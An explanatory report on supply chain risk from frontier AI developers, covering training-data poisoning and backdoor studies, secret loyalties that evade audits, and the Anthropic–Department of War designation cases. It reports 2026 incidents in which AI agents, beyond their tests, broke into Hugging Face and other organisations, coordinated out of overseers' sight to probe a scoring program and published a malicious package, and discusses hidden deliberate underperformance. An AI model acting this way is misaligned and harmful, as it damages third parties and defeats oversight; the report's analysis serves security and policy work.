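# How governments apply supply chain security rules to developers of frontier AI models

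## Supply chain security and how an AI model reaches a government

Supply chain risk management means finding, assessing and reducing the risk that a supplier or its product harms the buyer. Governments have long applied it to telecommunications equipment, computer hardware and software. Some now apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, designated the developer Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its Claude models. Many of the methods now used were first developed to deal with software from trusted vendors that contained something the buyer had not asked for.

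### Why buyers vet suppliers

A government that buys a complex product seldom knows how the supplier made it. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats this lack of knowledge as the main obstacle to spotting risk. Suppliers also have suppliers of their own, and the government knows less about each further tier. An agency that commissions a custom system can write detailed security requirements into the contract, but it has less bargaining power when it buys a commercial product made for the world market, and mostly takes what is on sale.

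The attack on SolarWinds, a Texas software company, shows that an honest vendor can still deliver compromised software. Federal agencies used its Orion program to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service entered the company's networks as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The intruders first did a trial run with harmless code, as GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) recounts. From February 2020 they planted hidden code in a file that SolarWinds unknowingly built into Orion updates and sent out. Nearly 18,000 customers received a tampered update, which gave the intruders a way into their systems. The intruders used it against a much smaller group of valuable targets, mainly for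 espionage. These included nine federal agencies, according to a GAO count cited in Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The attack began to come to light only in November 2020, when the security firm FireEye noticed an intrusion into its own systems.

Customers' checks were not designed to catch malicious code in a genuine vendor update. Claims Journal's *Suspected Russian Hackers Target Frail U.S. Supply Chain* (2020) reported that updates that demonstrably came from the vendor, as the Orion updates did, received minimal scrutiny, and that IT departments tested them for compatibility with their other programs. Few agencies had many other safeguards. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) cites a 2020 review of 23 agencies, in which auditors found that none had fully adopted the practices they had identified for reducing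 supply chain risk.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security specialists break risk into three parts. The threat is the actor or event that could do harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets the harm in, and the consequence, or impact, is what the buyer loses. If any of the three is close to zero, so is the risk. Boyens and colleagues define supply chain risk in these terms, as the potential for harm when threats exploit vulnerabilities in a product or in the chain that delivers it. Analysts using their assessment template examine threat, vulnerability and impact in turn. They estimate likelihood from the threat and vulnerability, weigh it against the impact to judge the buyer's exposure, and then choose a response.

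In the SolarWinds case, the threat was a skilled foreign intelligence service. One vulnerability was in the vendor's process for building updates, and another was customers' willingness to install whatever the vendor sent. The consequences varied by customer and were most serious where Orion monitored a government department's network.

Each part needs a different remedy. A government cannot abolish a hostile intelligence service, but it can avoid suppliers that the service can direct. It can reduce the vulnerability by testing updates and asking for evidence of how the vendor builds them. It can limit the consequence by restricting what the product can reach and keeping a substitute available. All of this costs money, and suppliers pass on the cost of extra testing and documentation, so Boyens and colleagues tell buyers to weigh the price of a control against the harm it prevents.

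A supply chain threat need not be hostile. The NIST guide's scenarios include foreign control of a supplier and the insertion of malicious code, but also unintentional compromise and flaws in components that a supplier has reused. Two US procurement statutes differ on this point. One defines supply chain risk by what "an adversary" may do and the other by what "any person" may do, a difference that matters a great deal in the Anthropic dispute.

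### From raw data to a working model

An AI model's development pipeline runs from data collection through training, testing and hosting to updates, and includes the people and systems that do this work. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) sort the pipeline's ingredients into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and ask who creates, hosts and uses each. They count everyone who influences the final output as part of the supply chain, including companies that only store a file or run a server.

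A developer starts by gathering text, code and images, much of it from the web, and adds licensed collections and examples that it pays people to write. Sheh and Geappen distinguish the creators of data from the hosts that store it, the aggregators that define a collection and the users that train on it. In web-scale collections, these parties may not know one another, and a host may not know that its pages belong to a collection. An aggregator need not hold the data itself, so whoever controls one of those pages can alter what a developer later downloads.

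Specialists call malicious tampering of this kind data poisoning. Cyber security agencies from eight countries warn in joint guidance, available as NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, that the size and complexity of datasets make poisoning hard to detect. They also note that checksums, a common safeguard, cannot reveal changes made before publication. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it can confirm only that a copy matches what the source published.

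In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text, and a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Employees who control the training code, the mix of data or the computing cluster can change the resulting model, and so can an intruder who obtains their access. Attackers can also tamper with the software libraries that the training code uses. The joint guidance cites a 2024 case in which users of a tampered AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware along with it.

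A government customer usually sees none of this. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Melina Beykou writes that organisations buying AI products have limited or no insight into pretraining, datasets and weights, or into the services that host and update the model. Her commentary is an argument and includes no survey of buyers, but NIST's account of ordinary suppliers is consistent with her claim.

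In post-training, the developer turns the raw predictor into a product by training it further on sample answers and on scores that human raters or other models give to its output. This sets the model's manner, its skill at particular tasks and what it will decline to do. The people who write the examples and the scoring rules therefore strongly influence how the model behaves, and they can do so with comparatively little material. Buyers may be able to read a published statement of the intended behaviour, but they rarely see the examples or the scores.

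Testing is the first step at which a buyer can check the model for itself. The developer measures what the model can do and tries to provoke harmful output, sometimes with outside evaluators. Testers do not normally alter the weights, but the developer may do more post-training after a bad result. A government can also run its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon has the chance to test a model before deploying it. Such tests show how the model responds to the inputs that testers try. A model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, can pass every test if nobody tries the trigger.

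The developer next packages the weights into files, along with settings and the code that loads them. The dangers at this stage resemble those of ordinary software. NCSC New Zealand describes attacks in which someone adds malicious code to the package so that it runs when a user opens the model, and others that hide fragments of malware among the weights, where antivirus programs may not scan. Release engineers can make such changes, as can anyone with write access to the store that customers download from. A buyer that receives the files can insist on formats that hold weights and no executable code, and can compare checksums, but one that only sends questions to a remote service never handles the files.

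Whoever hosts the model then sets the standing instructions that precede each request, the filters on inputs and outputs, and the logging, so two customers can get different behaviour from identical weights. When the developer later issues an update, the choices made at every earlier step may change at once, even though the interface looks the same. The joint guidance recommends that organisations keep a register of approved model versions and test each new version before using it. This is more than most Orion customers did, and it assumes that the customer controls when to switch versions.

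### How a model differs from ordinary software

A model's behaviour is learned, so nobody can determine it by reading code. In the SolarWinds case, investigators could trace the intrusion to hidden code in a particular file, which engineers could remove. A poisoned model has no equivalent code to remove, because what it learned from the tampered data is spread through the same weights that produce its useful behaviour. Techniques for examining weights exist, but the eight agencies describe the field as still evolving.

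In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) examined seven kinds of AI-related data, from training sets and weights to the interfaces that programs use to call a model. He concluded that the older security practices of access control, monitoring and encryption could address many of the risks. He found two clear exceptions: poisoned training data, which encryption does not remove, and backdoors in neural networks.

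The developer also shapes what the model will refuse. Unlike a word processor, a model may decline a writing task, because post-training has built its developer's view of proper use into the product. To a user, such a precaution can look much like a malfunction. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used a general commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Anthropic litigation, the company worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record indicated that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

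A developer can also limit use by contract alone, without training the model to follow the limit. A usage restriction is any limit on use that a developer sets by contract, by training or by both. The distinction between contract and training matters because a contract cannot stop a running program.

The market is also narrow. Few developers work at the frontier, although public repositories hold many models (Beykou counts over 2.5 million on Hugging Face alone as of February 2026). Built In, a technology trade site, reported that Pentagon officials had negotiated with four frontier developers (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic) and that until the dispute Claude was the only model they permitted for classified uses. One department's dealings are weak evidence about the whole market, but they show how a flaw in one model, or a dispute with one developer, could affect many offices at once.

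Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining people who had come to rely on the old model would take much longer. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude.

### Three forms of delivery

How much a developer can still do after the sale depends on where the model runs. The table shows what typically applies under each arrangement, though the contract or technical set-up may change this.

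| | Developer's own cloud | Government-controlled network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The developer | The government or its contractor | The buyer |
| Can the developer change it? | Yes, at any time | Only through a new version that the operator installs | No |
| Can the developer see its use? | Yes, within the terms of the contract | Only if the operator shares the information | No |
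| Can the developer stop its use? | Yes, by closing access | Not technically; it can withhold new versions or rely on the contract | Not technically; it can rely on the licence |
| What the buyer can examine | Outputs | Outputs and logs, sometimes the files | Outputs, files and weights |

A developer that runs its model on its own cloud keeps nearly full control of it. The customer sends a prompt over a network and receives an answer, and the developer can add a filter, replace the model or refuse service. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, can detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful and, in some instances, intervene. This arrangement allows the quickest repairs when somebody finds a fault, but it also leaves the customer most exposed to a developer that changes its mind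 or an intruder who gains the developer's access.

Claude reached the US military by another route, through partner companies. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon Web Services to offer its models to defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open's *The Claude War*. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through such partners' platforms. The usage restrictions on the department's work are purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring system cannot affect what the model does.

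These details come largely from Anthropic's own declarations, and a company accused of keeping hidden control over its models has reason to deny it. They carry more weight than an ordinary denial because the court listed them among the undisputed facts, and because the government backed away from its initial claim that Anthropic kept access to deployed models. Axios reported that the company's filing in the appeals court took the same position, saying it had no visibility, technical control or "kill switch" after deployment. The finding applies only to this deployment. If a network let the developer install updates remotely, the government would be closer to the position of an Orion customer.

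When a buyer downloads a model's weights, it has the model itself. It can run the model on an isolated machine, keep one version for as long as it likes, and retrain it to remove refusals. The developer cannot recall or repair the file. The buyer must therefore check the model itself, and must also confirm that the file is the one the developer released, since others can alter a public model and upload it again. Sharing platforms run security checks, but NCSC New Zealand cites 2025 research that found malicious model files still getting past them.

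Running a model on a government's own isolated network prevents the developer from interfering with it later, but does not remove anything put into the weights before delivery. A backdoor or a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to advance the interests of someone other than the user or stated owner) could affect the model's answers without any outside connection. A government that runs a model this way therefore has most reason to examine the steps that took place inside the developer's company, months before the files arrived.

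## What it means for an AI developer to be compromised

A government that calls a supplier compromised may mean several things. Spies may have infiltrated the company. An owner or a foreign government may be able to give it orders. The company may have built in limits that the buyer does not want. Something may have altered the product without anyone at the company noticing. In all four situations, the product may not do what the supplier told the buyer it would, but the person responsible and the remedy differ.

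| The developer is | Who acts | Does the developer know? | Must anyone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrated | A spy, a thief with stolen credentials or a disloyal employee | Usually not, until someone discovers the intrusion | Yes, but not the company |
| Controlled | An owner or government that can compel the company | Yes, at least the managers who carry out an order | No, obedience is enough |
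| Acting on its own account | The developer itself | Yes | No, the motive may be caution or profit |
| Unaware | A stranger who alters training data, the developer's own AI agents, or nobody in particular | No | No, an accident is enough |

The categories overlap. Russian intelligence penetrated SolarWinds, and the company did not notice for well over a year. The "unaware" category is mainly useful for companies that have not been penetrated. Such a company may guard its systems well and still train a model on a web page that a stranger has altered, or give a task to an AI agent that does it wrongly.

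### What tampering can put into a model

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide attacks on models into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to reveal most sabotage. Subversion is harder to deal with, and they grade it by sophistication.

The mildest form of compromise is a consistent political slant. Testers can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects, because it needs no trigger, but they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a particular marking on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target. The most serious form is a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model would seek ways to help the attacker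 in any situation, without a trigger, and adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors already feasible, but think current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation that this kind of loyalty would require.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term more broadly. Under its definition, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the people who run, audit or use it. The loyalty may be narrow, with a password triggering one fixed action, or broad, with the model choosing when and how to act. A narrow loyalty is close to an ordinary backdoor, and researchers can build one today even if Banerjee and Aarne are right about the sophisticated kind.

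The requirement of intent makes some cases hard to classify from outside. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this behaviour was unintended and arose from the information the model had about its origins. If that is correct, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under the definition, because nobody meant to give it one. A customer would have received the same answers either way, so could not have determined the intent from the answers alone.

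### How feasible tampering is

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute for data science and AI) published the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining data up to that time. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which trained the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

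In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents and worked on every size of model with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

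Gibberish is easy to measure, but a user would also notice it quickly. In its account of the work, Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which previous researchers had found harder to instil. It also said that attackers have always found it harder to get their documents into a developer's training data than to write enough of them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

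Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, so that a trigger would make the model issue an attacker's command on the user's machine. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The backdoor survived, and it worked better in larger models. When the trigger was ordinary text that might occur naturally on the target's machines, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The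 poisoned agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they matched clean models on tests of ability.

Counting the attack as successful if one attempt in 32 works makes it look more reliable than a single attempt would be, though Hu and colleagues reply that a real attacker would also have many chances. A larger reservation is the quantity of poison. A share of 0.1% came to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text), more than 200 times the amount in the 250 documents of the 2025 study. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, close to the amount in the 2025 study, the attack on the largest model still succeeded some of the time. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so applying either result to them is a large extrapolation.

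Banerjee and Aarne extrapolate to a model with five trillion parameters. They suppose that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough and that the developer's filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would then have to plant 250,000 documents, which would still make up only about 0.0003% of the training data. The arithmetic is sound, but Anthropic left open whether 250 documents would be enough for a model that large. Banerjee and Aarne also describe the results of poisoning the public web as uncertain, because the attacker cannot control whether a developer selects the planted text or what the model learns from it.

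Someone with access to post-training has a more dependable method. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, retrained public models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician, creating what they describe as the first examples of narrow secret loyalties. In about 70% of test conversations where the user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. It did so in at most one in 40 conversations where the user held no such views, and in at most one in 100 that concerned a different politician. Auditors who could only question the models never detected the loyalty unless they already knew whom it favoured, and mostly failed even then.

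These models had learned one type of response to one type of situation, far short of the independent scheming that Banerjee and Aarne have in mind. The loyalty was also harder to instil than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which needed fewer than 1,000 examples in the same set-up. The main training set for the loyalty contained about 60,000 conversations. More ambitious tampering may therefore leave more for a developer to find, and an automated check of the training data did pick out poisoned conversations.

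The closest case outside a laboratory involves DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the model learned from that text, which gave users a way to bypass its safety limits. This weakened the model's refusals but did not turn it against its users. The experiments show that tampering is possible under certain conditions, but neither they nor the DeepSeek case shows that anyone has sabotaged a released model to harm its buyers.

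### Intruders and disloyal staff

The known breaches at AI companies mostly involve leaked or stolen information. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, mentions a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how its systems were designed, and a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. A spy who wants to alter a model needs more than read access to files. Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about people who can add poisoned examples to the post-training data, or who can replace the genuine weights with those of a doctored model trained elsewhere. They are less worried about crude edits to the weights, because developers save copies throughout training and a sudden loss of quality is easy to notice.

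A foreign intelligence service can break into a developer's systems from outside or recruit someone who already has access. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers because states have the money, the skill and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers because the threat of prosecution deters some people. The two groups overlap when a state recruits an employee. Junior engineers can be as dangerous as senior ones, since they work directly with training data and weights and attract less attention.

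Insiders at a frontier developer can also use stronger models than the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Staff may also work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. An employee who intends harm could misuse these models, which are also targets for theft or alteration. The programs that monitor a model are targets too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a program that screens a model's input or output for dangerous content.

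Developers publicly accept that insiders are a danger, but they say much less about whether they could stop one backed by a state. OpenAI's safety framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, requires safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal or external", but a buyer cannot tell from this whether OpenAI meets that standard. Delaney and colleagues treat reporting on insider threats as a gap in current industry practice. They recommend that companies report to regulators in confidence, since publishing details of the defences could help the people they are meant to stop. According to the Cipher Brief piece, some experts believe that commercial security products and standard practices cannot currently protect internet-connected systems against nation states.

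### Owners, governments and executives

A developer is under outside control if an owner or a government can make it change its product or hand over information. This power may exist for years before anyone uses it. The company need not be hostile, since its managers may carry out an order they dislike, and the law may forbid them to tell customers. A developer that receives an order can change a model on its own cloud overnight, but it cannot change a copy that users have already downloaded, though an earlier order may have affected how that model was made.

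A company's executives can also misuse it. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. They cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud, among other corporate scandals, as a precedent. Volkswagen's cars carried software that reduced emissions during official tests, which is closely parallel to a hidden function in a model.

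Researchers disagree about whether executives or foreign states are the greater threat. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, excerpted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that government officials or foreign adversaries could introduce secret loyalties, but consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. Banerjee and Aarne rank states first. The two groups disagree partly because Davidson and his co-authors study how a small group could seize power, while Banerjee and Aarne ask who is likely to attack American AI systems.

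An executive who alters a model without the rest of the company knowing is an insider, and the company is a victim. If the leadership adopts a function or a limit as company policy, the developer is acting deliberately and on its own account, but its reasons may be innocent. A company may train a model to decline work that the company considers dangerous, or it may restrict use by contract, as Anthropic did with the US military. A buyer may find such a limit unacceptable without having any reason to think the developer is dishonest.

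### Developers that do not know what changed

AI agents now do much of the work of building new models, which gives a developer another way to lose track of its own product. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), written for the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research, collects public figures on this work. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Agents also generate and filter training data, supply some of the scores used in post-training and help to evaluate new models. An agent with a goal that its developer did not intend could use any of these tasks to pass that goal on to a successor, and could interfere with the tests that would expose the change. An agent could also alter the product by mistake.

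The share of code that a model writes does not in itself show that the developer has lost control, because people could still check all of it carefully. At Anthropic, though, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week, and people read only about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. The estimate covers only flagged transcripts and leaves out any checks engineers make on their own agents' code. However, frontier developers have reported that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

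Pistillo and colleagues find that humans still set the overall direction of research and approve releases, although Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. They argue for mandatory transparency and rely on figures that the companies chose to publish, based on the companies' own measures. Their paper is better evidence of how much work agents do than of how often that work goes wrong.

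Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can do serious damage that nobody asked for. In one, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the model repository Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

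Anthropic disclosed similar events later that month. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models put a malicious package on a public site where programmers download Python code, and it ran on 15 systems. This was a small software supply chain attack that no human had planned. Pistillo and colleagues add that agents have tried to hack government websites, and that similar incidents have involved all the leading AI companies.

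OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which matters as much to a government buyer as the break-in does. It means that a leading developer can be unaware of what a large group of its agents is doing, even when an outside company can see the effects. The incidents also weaken part of Banerjee and Aarne's argument. They thought current models probably couldn't tamper with their successors, but these agents were capable enough to break into real organisations and, at OpenAI, to work together on a large scale.

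Breaking into another company is different from secretly changing the next model in a way that testing misses. The reports describe attacks on outside systems, but no altered product that reached customers. Unnoticed alteration by AI agents is therefore a plausible danger with no confirmed case. Regulators have begun to address this danger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Delaney and colleagues explain, requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models.

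### Hard cases

If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights and changes nothing, the developer has been penetrated, and the theft may do great harm. Delaney and colleagues point out that a thief can remove a stolen model's safety training and use it without any of the developer's safeguards. But a customer's own copy still works exactly as it did before. Security specialists separate confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (keeping it unaltered), and this kind of theft damages only confidentiality. It should still worry the customer, because a thief who could read the weights may also have been able to change them. The next step is to find out what access the thief had and to compare the delivered files with the developer's records. If the files match and the thief had no way into the training process, the theft alone is a weak reason to stop using the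 model.

A developer that openly trains its model to refuse a task presents a different problem. The developer made this choice itself, and the model does what the developer said it would do. A buyer may need a model that will perform the task, and may have good reason to go elsewhere, but the developer told it about the refusal before it relied on the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* draws a similar line for loyalties. Public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer documents, whereas a hidden one is designed to escape them. A buyer that calls an open refusal a compromise treats a developer it disagrees with the same as one that deceives it.

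A developer that hides a model's refusal misleads the buyer, even if its motive is good. For example, a company might train a model to do poor work on weapons research without telling its military customers, because it believes doing so will save lives. The product would be compromised and dangerous because users would rely on answers that the developer had deliberately made worse. This would be true even if the model served no particular person's interests and so had no secret loyalty. When a model openly declines a request, the user at least knows that something is missing.

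It may be hard to tell a hidden refusal from one the developer never noticed. Post-training teaches a model general habits, and no developer can list in advance every request the model will refuse. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, nothing suggested that Anthropic had planned the refusals. An unexpected refusal by itself is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Internal instructions to conceal the refusal, or training examples that taught the model to hide it, would be much stronger evidence, but only someone with access to the developer's records could find them.

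A foreign-owned developer with a clean record is the hardest of these cases, because there is no misconduct to examine. Its owner's government may have the power to compel it but may never have used that power. Supporters of excluding the company can argue that a good record proves little, because a backdoor may lie dormant until a crisis and a cloud model that works as intended today can change with the next update. The company can reply that this reasoning would exclude it whatever it did, since it cannot prove that it will never receive an order. Both arguments have merit, and their relative weight depends on what the buyer intends to do with the model and whether the developer can still access it after delivery. Foreign ownership alone cannot settle the matter, because every developer, including domestic ones, is subject to some government's orders.

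## Whether a developer's own limits on its model are a supply chain risk in law

Anthropic, an American company, openly told the US military what it could not do with Claude. Two federal courts have decided whether such limits make a developer a supply chain risk. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that they do not under Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), a defence procurement law. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate designation under Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

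### From a defence contract to two designations

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War was looser than its commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of fully autonomous weapons. According to Judge Lin's account of the undisputed facts, the department did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time. While the limits were in force, the department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

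The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

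Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the department's position a general policy on January 9, when he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

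Judge Lin later saw a contradiction between these threats, because the second would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The government could answer that an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the buyer cannot easily do without it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do business with it. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

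Hegseth's two formal determinations, one under each statute, are dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The department's Chief Information Officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Judge Lin dates this order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6. Negotiations were still under way on the morning of March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

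Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced online. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

The Washington judges declined on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical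 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On June 3, the department finished reconsidering the designation and reaffirmed it.

In August Judge Lin permanently set aside the Section 3252 designation. In September Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the Section 4713 designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two courts also reached opposite conclusions on Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18.

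### The department's reasons

Michael set out the department's rationale under Section 3252 in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Department rules required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and later said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers. The department's stated reasons under Section 4713 also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny.

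Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

Michael then explained how a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operational decisions, used the talks for its own publicity, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. None of this changed what Claude could do, or what Anthropic could do to Claude. Michael reasoned that it made Anthropic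 more likely to use whatever power it had over the model. His argument therefore fails if the company had no such power.

The claim about an approval role goes back to a meeting on December 4, 2025. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was in effect offering to relax a limit case by case, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policies. The department still had reason to dislike the offer, because a commander might have to wait for a private company's answer during an operation.

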